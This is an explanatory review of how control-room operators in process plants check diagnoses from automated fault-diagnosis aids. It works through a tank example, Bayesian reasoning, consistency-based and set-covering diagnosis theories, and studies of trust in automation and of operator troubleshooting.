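# How operators check automated diagnoses in process control, and what their trust depends on

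## The operator, the plant and the diagnostic aid

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run mostly under computer control, with a small crew watching from a control room. When equipment fails, the crew has to keep the plant safe and find out what has gone wrong. A diagnostic aid is software that identifies the probable fault and may also recommend a response or carry one out. Aids make mistakes, so the operator must decide whether the diagnosis fits what is happening in the rest of the plant. Engineers and psychologists have studied that decision, and operators' trust in the aids, for more than forty years.

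In an invented example, a tank feeds a pump. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through the pump at a steady rate, and a gauge measures the level. An alarm sounds when the level reading drops below 30 per cent. The diagnostic aid displays a cause, "inlet valve blocked", and a remedy, opening a bypass line around the valve. If the diagnosis is right and the operator does nothing, the tank will empty and the pump will run dry. But a faulty gauge that reads too low would set off the same alarm. The tank might then be nearly full, and opening the bypass would make it overflow. A flow meter on the inlet helps the operator tell the two cases apart, because a blocked valve lets little liquid through. The operator can check the meter before acting or open the bypass without checking.

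### Supervisory control

A controller runs the tank for the operator. It compares the gauge reading with a target, say 60 per cent, and opens the inlet valve wider when the reading is low. The new level becomes the controller's next reading, which closes the loop. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe the human side of this arrangement as supervisory control. A person sets the initial conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from a computer that closes the loop. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary.

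Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. The operator plans (for example, by deciding how full the tank should be tonight), instructs the computer by entering the target, monitors what follows, intervenes if the automatic control falls short, and learns something for the next plan. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat quickly, while learning feeds back into planning over much longer periods. They also allow a broader sense of supervisory control that includes computers that only transform data into integrated displays, so an aid that only displays a diagnosis still counts.

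Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who controlled plants manually would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring doesn't have that feel for the process. If an alarm sounds and they have to act at once, they act on very little information, which is when a ready-made diagnosis is most attractive.

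### What reaches the screen

From the control room, the operator sees the tank only through instruments. Many instruments send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and a current outside that range shows that something is wrong with the measurement. OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, which reproduces terms from the international alarm standard, lists a "bad-measurement alarm" for this case and an "instrument diagnostic alarm" that a device generates to indicate its own fault. But a gauge stuck at 25 per cent still sends a current within the normal range, so it may trigger neither alarm.

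Control loops can hide faults too. Suppose the tank springs a small leak. The controller lets in more liquid, the level stays at 60 per cent, and the only trace is an inflow that exceeds the outflow. If the leak grows until the valve is fully open, the level begins to fall and the alarm sounds, perhaps hours after the leak began. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage", in which the automatic system counteracts the change, so that the trend may not appear until it is beyond control.

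Alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can read them. The standard's term for this is an alarm flood, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994, a lightning strike upset the process, and the operators worked under a heavy load of alarms for hours. In the last eleven minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, about 25 times the rate in the standard's example. Nobody noticed in time that liquid was building up in a vessel, which overfilled. *Explosion et incendies*, the Belgian account from Direction risques chimiques, traces the trouble to a valve that had closed on a low-level alarm and failed to reopen, while the control room display showed it as open.

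### Alarm, diagnosis, recommendation

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action, generally set off when a measurement passes a defined limit. A diagnosis identifies the problem, and a recommendation is a proposed response to it. In the tank example, the alarm is "level low", the diagnosis is "inlet valve blocked" and the recommendation is "open the bypass".

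The reading, the diagnosis and the recommendation carry different risks of error. "Level reading below 30 per cent" remains true even if the gauge has failed, because it describes only the reading. "Inlet valve blocked" is a claim about equipment that nobody has looked at. The recommendation depends on further assumptions, such as that the bypass works and the tank has room. A correct diagnosis can therefore come with a bad recommendation, for example if a maintenance crew took the bypass line apart that afternoon.

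Alarm systems traditionally leave diagnosis to the operator. Under the international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the alarm system notifies operators of abnormal conditions and supports their response, and the standard's model of the operator has the steps detect, diagnose and respond. But an alarm's prescribed response can already include some of the diagnosis. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, asks that every alarm have a defined response. If the defined response to a low level is to add liquid, whoever wrote it has already assumed that the gauge is right.

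Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe messages ranging from neutral facts through advice and recommendations to instructions and direct orders. They argue that the form of a message implicitly assigns authority and responsibility, whatever its content. "Inflow is 2 litres a second with the valve command at 100 per cent" leaves more of the judgement to the operator than "open the bypass" does.

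### Four stages, and how much the machine does

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort the work a machine can take over into four stages, and designers can automate each one to varying degrees. The table applies the stages to the tank.

| Stage | What the machine does | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the gauge and flow meters and displays the values | Finding the cause, choosing a response, acting |
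| Analysing information | Names a blocked inlet valve | Testing that diagnosis, choosing a response, acting |
| Deciding | Proposes opening the bypass | Accepting or rejecting the proposal, acting |
| Acting | Opens the bypass | Watching the result and reversing it if need be |

The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. It rises when automation reaches a later stage or does more within a stage, for example by displaying one diagnosis instead of a list of five candidates. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a trade-off model in which a higher degree of automation helps performance in routine running and harms it when the automation fails. The aid in the opening scene covers the first three stages, so the operator only has to answer yes or no. How good that answer can be depends on what the operator looks at first.

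### Kinds of aid

Rule-based aids use a stored list of rules that link patterns of symptoms to faults, such as "low level with low inflow means a blocked inlet valve". Model-based aids use physics to calculate the readings a healthy plant would give, then look for where the actual readings differ. Learned classifiers are programs that engineers fit to records of past or simulated faults. They match new readings to the fault whose records are most similar.

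For the tank, the physical model can be a single line of bookkeeping. Liquid cannot vanish, so the volume in the tank must change at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow:

dV/dt = q_in − q_out

If the meters show 10 litres a second going into a tank and 8 coming out, the tank should be gaining 120 litres a minute and the gauge should be rising. If the gauge is falling, either liquid is escaping somewhere or at least one instrument is wrong. The operator cannot tell which from this calculation alone, but can use it to detect faults that nobody foresaw.

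Rasmussen and Goodstein were writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when designers were storing more and more prepared diagnoses in procedures and computer tables. They warned that such tables risk giving trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare ones. They wanted the computer to test live data instead, by checking that sensors agree with one another and that mass and energy balance. They conceded that real systems would have to combine the approaches.

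### Why a person still checks

Some faults develop too quickly for anyone to check a diagnosis. Bainbridge argues that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot build one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down and operators can diagnose the fault afterwards. Rasmussen and Goodstein put the search for the physical cause last in the general order of priorities during a major disturbance, after judging whether to move the plant to a safer state and whether other equipment can take over the lost function. Checking a diagnosis matters most between these extremes, when operators have a few minutes and the right action depends on the cause.

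Designers keep a person in that position partly because the aid can diagnose only a limited set of faults. Rasmussen and Goodstein call the operator the designer's representative on site, who completes the design for situations that the designer did not foresee. An aid with rules only for a blocked valve, a leak and a pump fault may well display one of those three when something else happens. The operator may have information that the aid lacks, such as that a contractor was working on the inlet pipe at four o'clock. Training is also limited because, as Bainbridge observes, no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. Trainers can still teach general strategies for diagnosing one.

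Failed sensors can also mislead a diagnostic aid. The controller, the alarm and the aid may all take their level reading from the same gauge, so three displays that agree may be only one piece of evidence. At Milford Haven, an aid that relied on the valve's displayed position would have had grounds to rule out the valve as the cause, even though it had stayed shut. A person can check without the instruments, by sending a colleague to look at the valve or by asking whether a tank that is supposedly nearly empty sounds hollow.

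The operator is also responsible for the plant. In British practice, an operator's response can count as one of the barriers against a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* specifies that an alarm function credited with reducing such a risk should include a response from an operator, not an automated one. The lower class of these functions can be credited with cutting the risk by a factor of up to ten, and the higher class by more. If the operator merely passes on what the aid displays, the barrier is only as reliable as the aid. According to Bainbridge, people are also kept in the system because the public will not accept high-risk plants without them.

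Bainbridge also objects to asking a person to make sure a computer decides correctly. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can retrace its decisions in real time, and the monitor has "an impossible task". This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a computer's calculations, but checking a diagnosis is a narrower job, because the operator can compare the result with the plant without retracing the calculations. In the tank scene that takes one glance at a flow meter. It is harder when the useful reading is difficult to find, comes from the same instrument that misled the aid, or arrives among 275 alarms.

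### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will do its job. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review, define it a little more precisely as an attitude, based on beliefs, that an agent will help someone reach their goals under "uncertainty and vulnerability". If the tank operator expects "inlet valve blocked" to be correct because the aid has been right all year, the operator trusts the aid. Sheridan and Hennessy write that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its actual merits. An operator who wrongly doubts a good system may spend a lot of time checking it, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

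Reliance is what the operator does with the aid. An operator who opens the bypass without looking at the flow meter is relying on the aid, and one who opens it after the meter has confirmed the diagnosis is relying on it less. Lee and See argue that trust, an attitude, must be distinguished from reliance, a behaviour, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator who seriously doubts the aid may accept its diagnosis because three other alarms are sounding, while another who trusts it completely may still read the meter because the site procedure requires it.

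Overreliance means relying on the aid more than its accuracy and the consequences of its errors justify. Suppose the aid is right about 95 low-level alarms in 100, the meter takes ten seconds to read, the pump has five minutes left, and an overflow would put flammable liquid on the ground. Skipping the meter is then overreliance, even though it will usually turn out well. If a wrong diagnosis led to nothing worse than a wasted phone call, skipping it might be sensible. People also rely too little on automation. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so put the controllers' benefits at risk.

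An operator makes a commission error by acting on the aid's diagnosis or advice when it is wrong. For example, the operator opens the bypass as the aid advises, but the gauge has failed and the tank overflows. The error does not prove that the operator skipped the check, because someone who reads the flow meter and misinterprets it can make the same error.

An operator makes an omission error when they miss a fault because the aid gave no alarm. Suppose instead that the inlet valve really does block, but the gauge has stuck at 60 per cent, so no alarm sounds and the aid displays nothing. Both flow meters are working and show liquid leaving the tank and almost none coming in. Hearing no alarm, the operator does not look at them until the pump runs dry.

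## The logic of testing a diagnosis against symptoms

A symptom is any reading or event that differs from what a healthy plant would show. Operators can use symptoms to check an automated aid's diagnosis in two ways. In forward reasoning, they start from the observed symptoms, work out a fault that would explain them, and compare it with the aid's diagnosis. In backward reasoning, they start from the aid's diagnosis, work out which symptoms that fault would cause, and look for them.

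Authors don't use "forwards" and "backwards" consistently. The tutorial *Production Systems Are Plausible* describes programs that reason forwards from evidence to a conclusion or backwards from a hypothesis to evidence for it, which agrees with the definitions here. But it also describes doctors as working from symptoms "back to" causes. Some authors call the step from a fault to its effects "forward" because it follows the order of causation. Finin and Morris (1989) point out in *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis* that inferring a cause from an observation could count as using a rule backwards. Readers who meet either word elsewhere can tell which sense is meant by checking where the reasoning starts.

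### A tank with three possible faults

Suppose the tank from the opening example holds 12,000 litres, so each percentage point of level is 120 litres. The pump draws 10 litres a second. The inlet valve passes 20 litres a second when fully open and proportionally less when partly closed. The controller moves the valve to keep the level sensor's reading at 60 per cent, so when everything is working properly, the valve stays half open.

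The control room displays four values: the valve command (how far open the controller is setting the valve), the inlet flow, the outlet flow and the level from the sensor. The tank also has a local gauge, a glass tube on its side that somebody has to walk over to read. The gauge shares no parts with the level sensor.

The table compares a healthy plant with one that has each of three faults: a tank leak of 2 litres a second, a blockage that cuts the inlet valve's capacity by a sixth, and a level sensor that reads 10 points too low. The operator would see the "transient" readings while the controller is still reacting and the "steady" readings once it has settled.

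| Condition | Valve command | Inlet and outlet flow, litres a second | Displayed level | Local gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50% | 10 in, 10 out | 60% | 60% |
| Leak, transient | Rises | Equal at first, then more in than out | Dips, then recovers | Dips, then recovers |
| Leak, steady | 60% | 12 in, 10 out | 60% | 60% |
| Blocked valve, transient | Rises | Less in than out, then more in than out | Dips, then recovers | Dips, then recovers |
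| Blocked valve, steady | 60% | 10 in, 10 out | 60% | 60% |
| Low-reading sensor, transient | Rises, then falls back | More in than out | Drops to 50%, then recovers | Climbs |
| Low-reading sensor, steady | 50% | 10 in, 10 out | 60% | 70% |

The steady readings follow from the mass balance, with a term added for the leak:

dV/dt = q_in − q_out − q_leak

With the leak, once the level stops moving, dV/dt is zero and the inlet flow exceeds the outlet flow by the size of the leak. The controller has to open the valve to 60 per cent to supply the extra 2 litres a second. A valve at 60 per cent normally passes 12 litres a second, but the blockage reduces its capacity by a sixth, so it passes 10. Both faults therefore produce the same valve command, and an operator who sees only that the command is high cannot tell which one has occurred.

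### How the control loop hides the fault

In all three cases the displayed level returns to 60 per cent. Bainbridge called this effect camouflage, and it is common in feedback control. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tested three detection methods on a helicopter model with a controller running, explains that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, making it harder to detect. In the tank, the leak and the blockage still affect the valve command, because the controller compensates for them to hold the level. An operator who watches only the level would miss both.

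A low-reading sensor is harder to spot, because the controller acts on the false reading. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) notes that bias and noise in the measurements misinform the controller. In this case, the controller adds 1,200 unneeded litres, and the true level settles at 70 per cent. All four control room values then match those of a healthy plant, and only the local gauge shows that something is wrong.

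With these numbers, the loop can mask a blockage that removes up to half the valve's capacity or a leak of up to 10 litres a second.

The timing of a reading also matters. After the valve blocks, inlet flow first falls below outlet flow. As the controller opens the valve, inlet flow must then exceed outlet flow for a while to refill the tank, and during those minutes the meters look as they would with a leak. Only a steady excess of inlet flow points to a leak. Automated methods can make the same mistake. Chang and Yu (1990), in *On-Line Fault Diagnosis Using the Signed Directed Graph*, found that diagnosis from a map of which variables raise or lower others could discard the true fault when a variable changed direction more than once, which they note is frequent in control loops.

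But the transient can also help identify the fault. When a leak starts, the level falls although the two flows are equal, while at the start of a blockage it falls because less liquid is coming in. Mosterman and Biswas (1999), in *Diagnosis of Continuous Valued Systems in Transient Operating Regions*, developed a method that compares the transient after an abrupt fault with the one each candidate fault would produce. Operators need practice with moving readings to make this comparison themselves. Bainbridge writes that simple pictures of the control panel are enough for training only when the settled readings identify the fault and there is time for them to settle.

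### Checking "blocked valve" in both directions

Suppose the aid has a rule that a high valve command with a normal level means a blocked inlet valve. The tank develops the 2-litre leak, the readings settle, and the aid displays "inlet valve blocked". For the past twenty minutes the valve command has been 60 per cent, the inlet flow 12, the outlet flow 10 and the displayed level 60 per cent.

An operator reasoning forward first sets the aid's diagnosis aside. Two litres a second more are entering the tank than the pump is taking out, so the level should have risen by a point a minute, or 20 points by now, but it hasn't moved. The liquid must be going somewhere else. A leak would explain that, and also the valve command, since the controller has to replace what escapes. The operator then compares "leak" with the aid's diagnosis, "inlet valve blocked", and finds that they disagree.

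An operator reasoning backward works out what symptoms a blocked valve would cause. The controller would open the valve wider to compensate, so the command should be above 50 per cent and the level should be back at its target. Both are true. Inlet and outlet flow should also be equal, because an intact tank with a steady level takes in as much as it lets out. The diagnosis fails because the two flows differ.

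The wrong diagnosis would have passed the backward check if the operator had stopped after two predictions. That mistake is easy to make because both predictions came true and nothing on the screen shows that a third is needed. Forward reasoning works only if the operator thinks of the right fault. When it works, it gives the operator a replacement diagnosis, whereas the backward check shows only that the aid is wrong.

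Engineers have automated the backward check. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, describe "fault envisionment", in which a program simulates a suspected fault and compares the result with every observation, including the normal ones. Any mismatch rules the fault out. But someone must list in advance every way each component can fail, and the list grows quickly for complicated components.

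Trainee technicians learn to test possible faults in a similar way. In Instrumentation Tools' *Problem in Water Level Control System*, a storage basin at a water works has run empty. The technician first asks whether the operators have looked into the basin themselves, and they have. The trainee then takes a list of possible faults and decides whether each one alone could account for all the measurements. Another Instrumentation Tools exercise recommends identifying the faulty instrument by looking for values that agree with each other. In the tank, a displayed level of 60 per cent and a local gauge reading of 70 would be a reason to do this.

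### Discriminating symptoms and Bayes' rule

A discriminating symptom is expected under one candidate fault but not under the others. A steady excess of inlet flow discriminates between a leak and a blocked valve. A high valve command is expected under both, but it distinguishes them from the low-reading sensor, which leaves the command at 50 per cent. Whether a symptom discriminates therefore depends on which faults are still in question.

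Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. It combines the probability of each fault before the reading with the probability of the reading under each fault. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time when it displays "inlet valve blocked", and a leak is the only rival. With B for a blocked valve, L for a leak and S for the symptom:

P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / [P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | L) × P(L)]

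The probabilities in this table are invented, but they are in line with the tank's behaviour.

| What the operator finds | Probability if the valve is blocked | Probability if there is a leak | Probability of a blocked valve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High valve command | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Inlet flow steadily above outlet flow | 0.02 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Inlet and outlet flow equal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 99% |

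For the second row, the blocked valve scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and the leak scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The blocked valve's share of the total is 0.018 / 0.113, or about 16 per cent. The 0.02 allows for the occasional faulty flow meter, and the 0.05 in the last row allows for leaks too small for the meters to detect.

The high valve command does not change the probability, so an operator reassured by it has learned nothing about whether the fault is a leak. Reading the flow meters can either overturn the diagnosis or come close to confirming it. If the three faults in the first table are the only candidates and the readings are steady, the necessary parameters for "inlet valve blocked" are the valve command and the two flows. Necessary parameters are the smallest set of readings that settles whether a diagnosis is right.

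The conclusion also depends on the starting figure of 90 per cent. If the aid were right 99 per cent of the time, the same excess of inlet flow would still leave a 68 per cent chance that the valve was blocked and that something was wrong with the reading. An operator could then reasonably look for more evidence before rejecting the diagnosis. A second symptom with the same probabilities would reduce this chance to about 4 per cent if it were independent of the first.

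Operators can easily overlook whether their observations are independent. Reading the same flow meter twice, or on two screens, counts as one observation. Finin and Morris describe MEDAS, a diagnostic program for hospital emergency rooms. When symptoms tended to occur together, it raised the probability of a disorder for the first one and only recorded the rest. Operators also can't count evidence that the aid has already used. If the aid named a blocked valve because the command was high, its 90 per cent record already includes that evidence.

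Most symptoms fall between useless and decisive. In a car repair example, Finin and Morris start with a 10 per cent chance of a bad choke. Poor mileage is twice as likely with a bad choke as without one, and stalling when cold is seven and a half times as likely. Together, these symptoms raise the probability of a bad choke to 62.5 per cent. Dead headlights have no connection with the choke, so they don't change the probability.

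The same reasoning helps in choosing what to check next. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) use a circuit in which multipliers feed adders. One adder should output 12 but outputs 10. The two most likely faults are in the adder and in one of the multipliers that feed it. The wire between them carries 4 if the multiplier is faulty and 6 if the adder is, so measuring that wire distinguishes the two faults. Measuring the other multiplier's output would not, because it should be 6 in either case. Their program picks the measurement that leaves the least uncertainty on average. An operator also has to consider how much time and attention a reading takes.

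### When the operator has to disturb the plant

Some faults produce the same readings while the plant runs normally. Suppose the leak could be in the tank or in the pipe between the inlet meter and the tank. Either way, the valve command is 60 per cent, the flows are 12 and 10, and both level readings are 60 per cent, so the operator can't tell which is leaking by watching the screen longer. But if the operator shuts the inlet valve and stops the pump, a leaking tank will lose about one percentage point of level a minute, while a tank with a leaking pipe will hold its level, as long as the pipe enters at the top.

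In what engineers call active diagnosis, someone adds a test signal purely to find the fault. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes this from passive diagnosis, which relies on measurements from routine operation. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) explains why the active approach is used. Identifying which fault has occurred is a much stronger requirement than detecting that one has occurred, and observation alone often fails to meet it.

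Operators can test a diagnosis without stopping production. An unblocked valve that always opens 10 points less than the controller commands would pass 10 litres a second at a command of 60 per cent, the same as the blocked valve. At 90 per cent, the blocked valve would pass 15 and the misaligned valve 16. Holding the command at 90 per cent for thirty seconds to tell them apart would raise the level by no more than 1.5 points. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) presents a method that automates this kind of test. In a simulation, the method calculated test inputs for a system under feedback control, with a limit on their energy to keep the disturbance small, and could still identify the correct model out of five after 400 time steps.

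Physical tests can expose wrong assumptions about equipment. Chemical Processing's *When a 'Closed' Control Valve Isn't Closed* describes a distillation tower with repeated plugging and upsets. A supposedly closed control valve was leaking, which hid equipment failures upstream until a simple level test revealed the leak.

### Consistency-based diagnosis

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out formal definitions of a correct diagnosis. The definitions differ in the conditions a diagnosis must meet.

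Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a description of how each component behaves when it is healthy. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is healthy, something must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction when we stop assuming they are healthy. The set must also be minimal, so that putting any of its members back among the healthy components brings the contradiction back. If SD is the system description, OBS the observations and Δ the set of suspects, Δ must be a minimal set for which

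SD ∪ OBS ∪ {component c is healthy, for every c not in Δ}

is consistent. The diagnosis doesn't have to predict the symptoms. It only has to be compatible with them.

Suppose the operator of the tank knows only that the valve command is 60 per cent and that the displayed level is steady. If the valve, pump, tank and sensor were all healthy, the valve would pass 12 litres a second, the pump would draw 10, the tank would fill, and the sensor would show the level rising. At least one of the four must therefore be faulty, and assuming a fault in any one of them removes the contradiction. The diagnosis "inlet valve blocked" passes the test so far, but so would a diagnosis of a fault in the pump, the tank or the sensor.

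The operator then reads the other instruments, and their readings rule out every single fault except one in the tank. If the valve alone were faulty, inlet flow would have to be 10, but the meter reads 12. If the pump alone were faulty, it would be drawing 12, but the outlet meter reads 10. If the level sensor alone were faulty, the local gauge would be climbing, but it is steady at 60 per cent.

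Because the theory needs only descriptions of healthy behaviour, it can point to a component that has failed in a way nobody foresaw. The disadvantage is that "the valve is faulty" covers any misbehaviour, including passing too much liquid. Lucas (1998), in *Analysis of notions of diagnosis*, notes that de Kleer and colleagues later extended the theory to include knowledge of abnormal behaviour. Another limit, which Reiter acknowledges, is that someone must list in advance the components that might fail. If the list leaves out the inlet pipe, the theory can never identify it as faulty. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that the first published procedure for finding all the diagnoses could miss some of them, and corrected it.

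### Set covering

Set covering begins with a table of faults and the symptoms each one may cause. Peng and Reggia (1986), in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, define a cover as a set of faults that together may cause every observed symptom. A cover counts as an explanation if it is also simple by some agreed criterion. They prefer the criterion that removing any fault from the cover would leave a symptom unexplained.

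For the tank, the table of steady symptoms would link a leak to a high valve command and excess inlet flow, a blocked valve to a high valve command, and a low-reading sensor to a local gauge reading above the displayed level. If the valve command is high and there is excess inlet flow, a leak explains both symptoms, but a blocked valve doesn't explain the excess flow, so that diagnosis fails the test.

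The two theories can give different results. Suppose the command is high but the flows are equal. Under Reiter's theory, a leak can't be the only fault, because a healthy valve at 60 per cent would pass 12 litres a second and the meter reads 10. Under set covering, a leak is still a possible explanation, because it may cause the high command and, according to the table, need not cause excess flow every time. An operator who asks only whether a fault could have caused the observed symptoms is applying the weaker test and will miss the significance of expected symptoms that are absent.

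Peng and Reggia fill this gap by adding probabilities. They score each set of faults by multiplying three numbers: how likely the faults are to produce the symptoms that are present, how likely they are not to produce the symptoms that are absent, and a weight for how common the faults are. When the flows are equal, the second number is small for a leak, so a leak scores low.

### Several faults at once, and faulty sensors

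With readings of 60 per cent, 12 and 10, and both level readings steady, the leak is the only single fault that passes Reiter's test. Three pairs of faults also pass. The valve could be blocked while the inlet meter reads high, the pump could be drawing 12 while the outlet meter reads low, or the level sensor and the local gauge could both be stuck while the tank fills. The aid's diagnosis passes only if the operator also assumes a broken flow meter.

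Reiter proves that when every current diagnosis makes a definite prediction about a reading, any new diagnosis that the reading introduces must be one that the reading ruled out, with further faults added. In the adder circuit, a surprising value of 5 on one wire rules out all four existing diagnoses and introduces four others, each with three faulty components. Adding some combination of faults can almost always make a favoured diagnosis fit a reading that contradicts it.

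The usual approach is to prefer single-fault explanations. Reiter argues that components normally fail independently, so two failures at once are less likely than one. This reasoning doesn't hold if one event damages both components, as when a power surge disables a valve and a meter, or if the single fault is very rare. In an example from Peng and Reggia, the observed symptoms could come from one disorder with a prior probability of 1 per cent, or from a pair with prior probabilities of 10 and 20 per cent. The pair is about 300 times as likely, partly because it produces the symptoms more reliably.

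Two faults can also cancel each other's symptoms. If the tank is leaking 2 litres a second and the inlet meter reads 2 litres a second low, the screen shows a command of 60 per cent, flows of 10 and 10, and a level of 60 per cent. This is exactly the pattern of a blocked valve, so the aid would display "inlet valve blocked", and an operator using the check that exposed the leak earlier would now confirm the wrong diagnosis. Lucas points out that set covering in its original form can't represent this kind of masking, because adding a fault can only add to the list of possible symptoms. Reiter's theory does include the leak and the faulty meter as a joint diagnosis, but a preference for single faults would rank it below the blocked valve.

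Any of these methods can produce a wrong diagnosis if it takes a faulty sensor's reading at face value. If the operator enters "inlet flow is 12" as a fact, and the true flow is 10, valid reasoning will lead to a diagnosis of a leak that doesn't exist. The remedy in Reiter's framework is to enter "the inlet meter displays 12" and add the meter to the list of components that may be faulty. In set covering, "inlet meter reads high" becomes another fault in the table, with its own symptoms. Both remedies lengthen the list of candidate diagnoses, so the operator needs more readings to choose among them.

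Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, assume that the observations are correct, but acknowledge that in many domains this can't be known for certain. They call an explanation that fits the record of what happened a candidate diagnosis, and it counts as a diagnosis only if the suspected components really are faulty. Their software agent checks this by testing the components. For the tank, that means sending someone to look for liquid on the ground.

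## How operators reason about faults and about a diagnosis they are given

Operators check an aid's diagnosis using the same knowledge and habits they use to find a fault on their own. Researchers have studied unaided diagnosis much more closely, so this section starts there.

### Finding a fault without an aid

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished two ways of searching for a fault. In a topographic search, the operator goes through the plant part by part, checking whether each is behaving normally. In a symptomatic search, the operator looks for a fault that matches the whole set of abnormal readings. The operator may recognise the set at once, look it up in a table of faults and symptoms, or guess a fault, work out what readings it would produce, and compare them with the actual ones.

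Suppose the tank has its leak of 2 litres a second and the operator has no aid. An operator searching topographically might follow the liquid. The inlet meter reads 12, which is high, and the outlet meter reads 10, which is normal. The level is steady, so the extra liquid must be escaping between the two meters. This reasoning requires knowing only how the plant normally behaves, so topographic search suits faults that nobody has seen before. But it wastes information by treating each reading only as normal or abnormal, and it may trace the fault to the area around the tank without identifying it.

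An operator who has dealt with a leak in the same tank before may recognise the readings in seconds. But recognition works only for familiar faults, and it can mislead when two faults look alike. For example, a leak and a blocked valve look alike to someone who checks only the valve command.

An operator forms a hypothesis by reasoning forward from the symptoms to a possible fault, such as a leak, and tests it by reasoning backward from that fault to other symptoms it would cause. A diagnostic aid forms the hypothesis for the operator, who still has to test it.

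The purpose of a diagnosis determines how far the search for a cause has to go. In *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, Rasmussen distinguishes diagnosis for explanation, compensation, repair and punishment. A control room operator usually needs to compensate for the fault, and may only need to know that the inlet valve is passing too little liquid. The maintenance crew needs to know what is stuck in the valve so they can repair it.

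### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Su and Govindaraj (1986), in *Fault Diagnosis in a Large Dynamic System*, watched expert trainees diagnose faults on a low-fidelity simulator of a marine power plant, one that made little attempt to look like a real engine room. They divided the trainees' work into forming hypotheses and evaluating them. Trainees formed hypotheses from a "feasible set" of faults that could go with the symptoms, and their performance was related to the set they started with. This makes sense, because trainees can only test for faults they have thought of. If the true fault is missing from the set, the trainee has to notice that nothing fits and start again.

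Recker, Govindaraj and Vasandani (1994), in *Troubleshooting Strategies in a Complex, Dynamical Domain*, looked at the same division of labour in more detail. Their simulator, Turbinia, modelled about 100 components of an oil-fired marine power plant. Thirty naval cadets practised on 28 faults over ten sessions of about an hour and then diagnosed ten faults, five of them new. The program recorded every mouse click. For each new fault, the cadets looked at an average of 25 gauges and 18 components and proposed an average of four diagnoses. They rarely went straight from the initial symptoms to a diagnosis. The researchers attributed this to inexperience, since people learn which symptoms go with which faults by seeing them often.

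Recker and colleagues then split the cadets at the median number of clicks. The less efficient half clicked more by definition, so the interesting result is where they made the extra clicks.

| Average per new fault | More efficient cadets | Less efficient cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges viewed | 16.8 | 33.4 |
| Components viewed | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| Plant diagrams opened | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Diagnoses proposed | 3.6 | 4.4 |

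The less efficient cadets looked at twice as many gauges as the others, and the gap widened on harder faults, but the number of diagnoses they proposed was not significantly different. Recker and colleagues concluded that these cadets were searching for an abnormal gauge in the hope that it would suggest a fault, while the others had a better idea of what might be wrong before they looked. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is inferred from the cadets' clicks, which don't record what they were thinking.

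In a second experiment with 24 cadets, the researchers limited the time available, the number of gauge readings, or both. Cadets looked at about 18 gauges per fault with no limits and about 10 with both. The time limit reduced the number of components they viewed but did not appear to harm their diagnoses, whereas the limit on gauge readings did. Operators under time pressure may therefore be able to skip some readings safely, as long as they can still get the ones they need. But the cadets were diagnosing without an aid, so this is only a hint about how well operators would check a diagnosis they are given.

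### How much is known about the direction of checking

There is very little direct evidence on whether operators reason forward from the symptoms or backward from the diagnosis once an aid has named a fault. No published study appears to have recorded which direction process operators reasoned in while they checked a diagnosis, whether by asking them to think aloud, tracking their eyes or logging the information they requested.

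Several experiments with simulated plants log which readings people open before they accept a diagnosis. These logs show how much people checked, but give little evidence of whether they reasoned backward from the diagnosis or forward from the readings. Suppose the aid displays "inlet valve blocked" and the operator opens the valve command, the inlet flow and the outlet flow. Someone reasoning backward would open all three to compare them with what the diagnosis implies. Someone reasoning forward would open them too, because they are the obvious place to start with any level problem. Eye tracking has the same weakness. Think-aloud recordings are better evidence of direction, since an operator who says "if it's blocked, the flows should be equal" is plainly reasoning backward, although people don't put everything they think into words.

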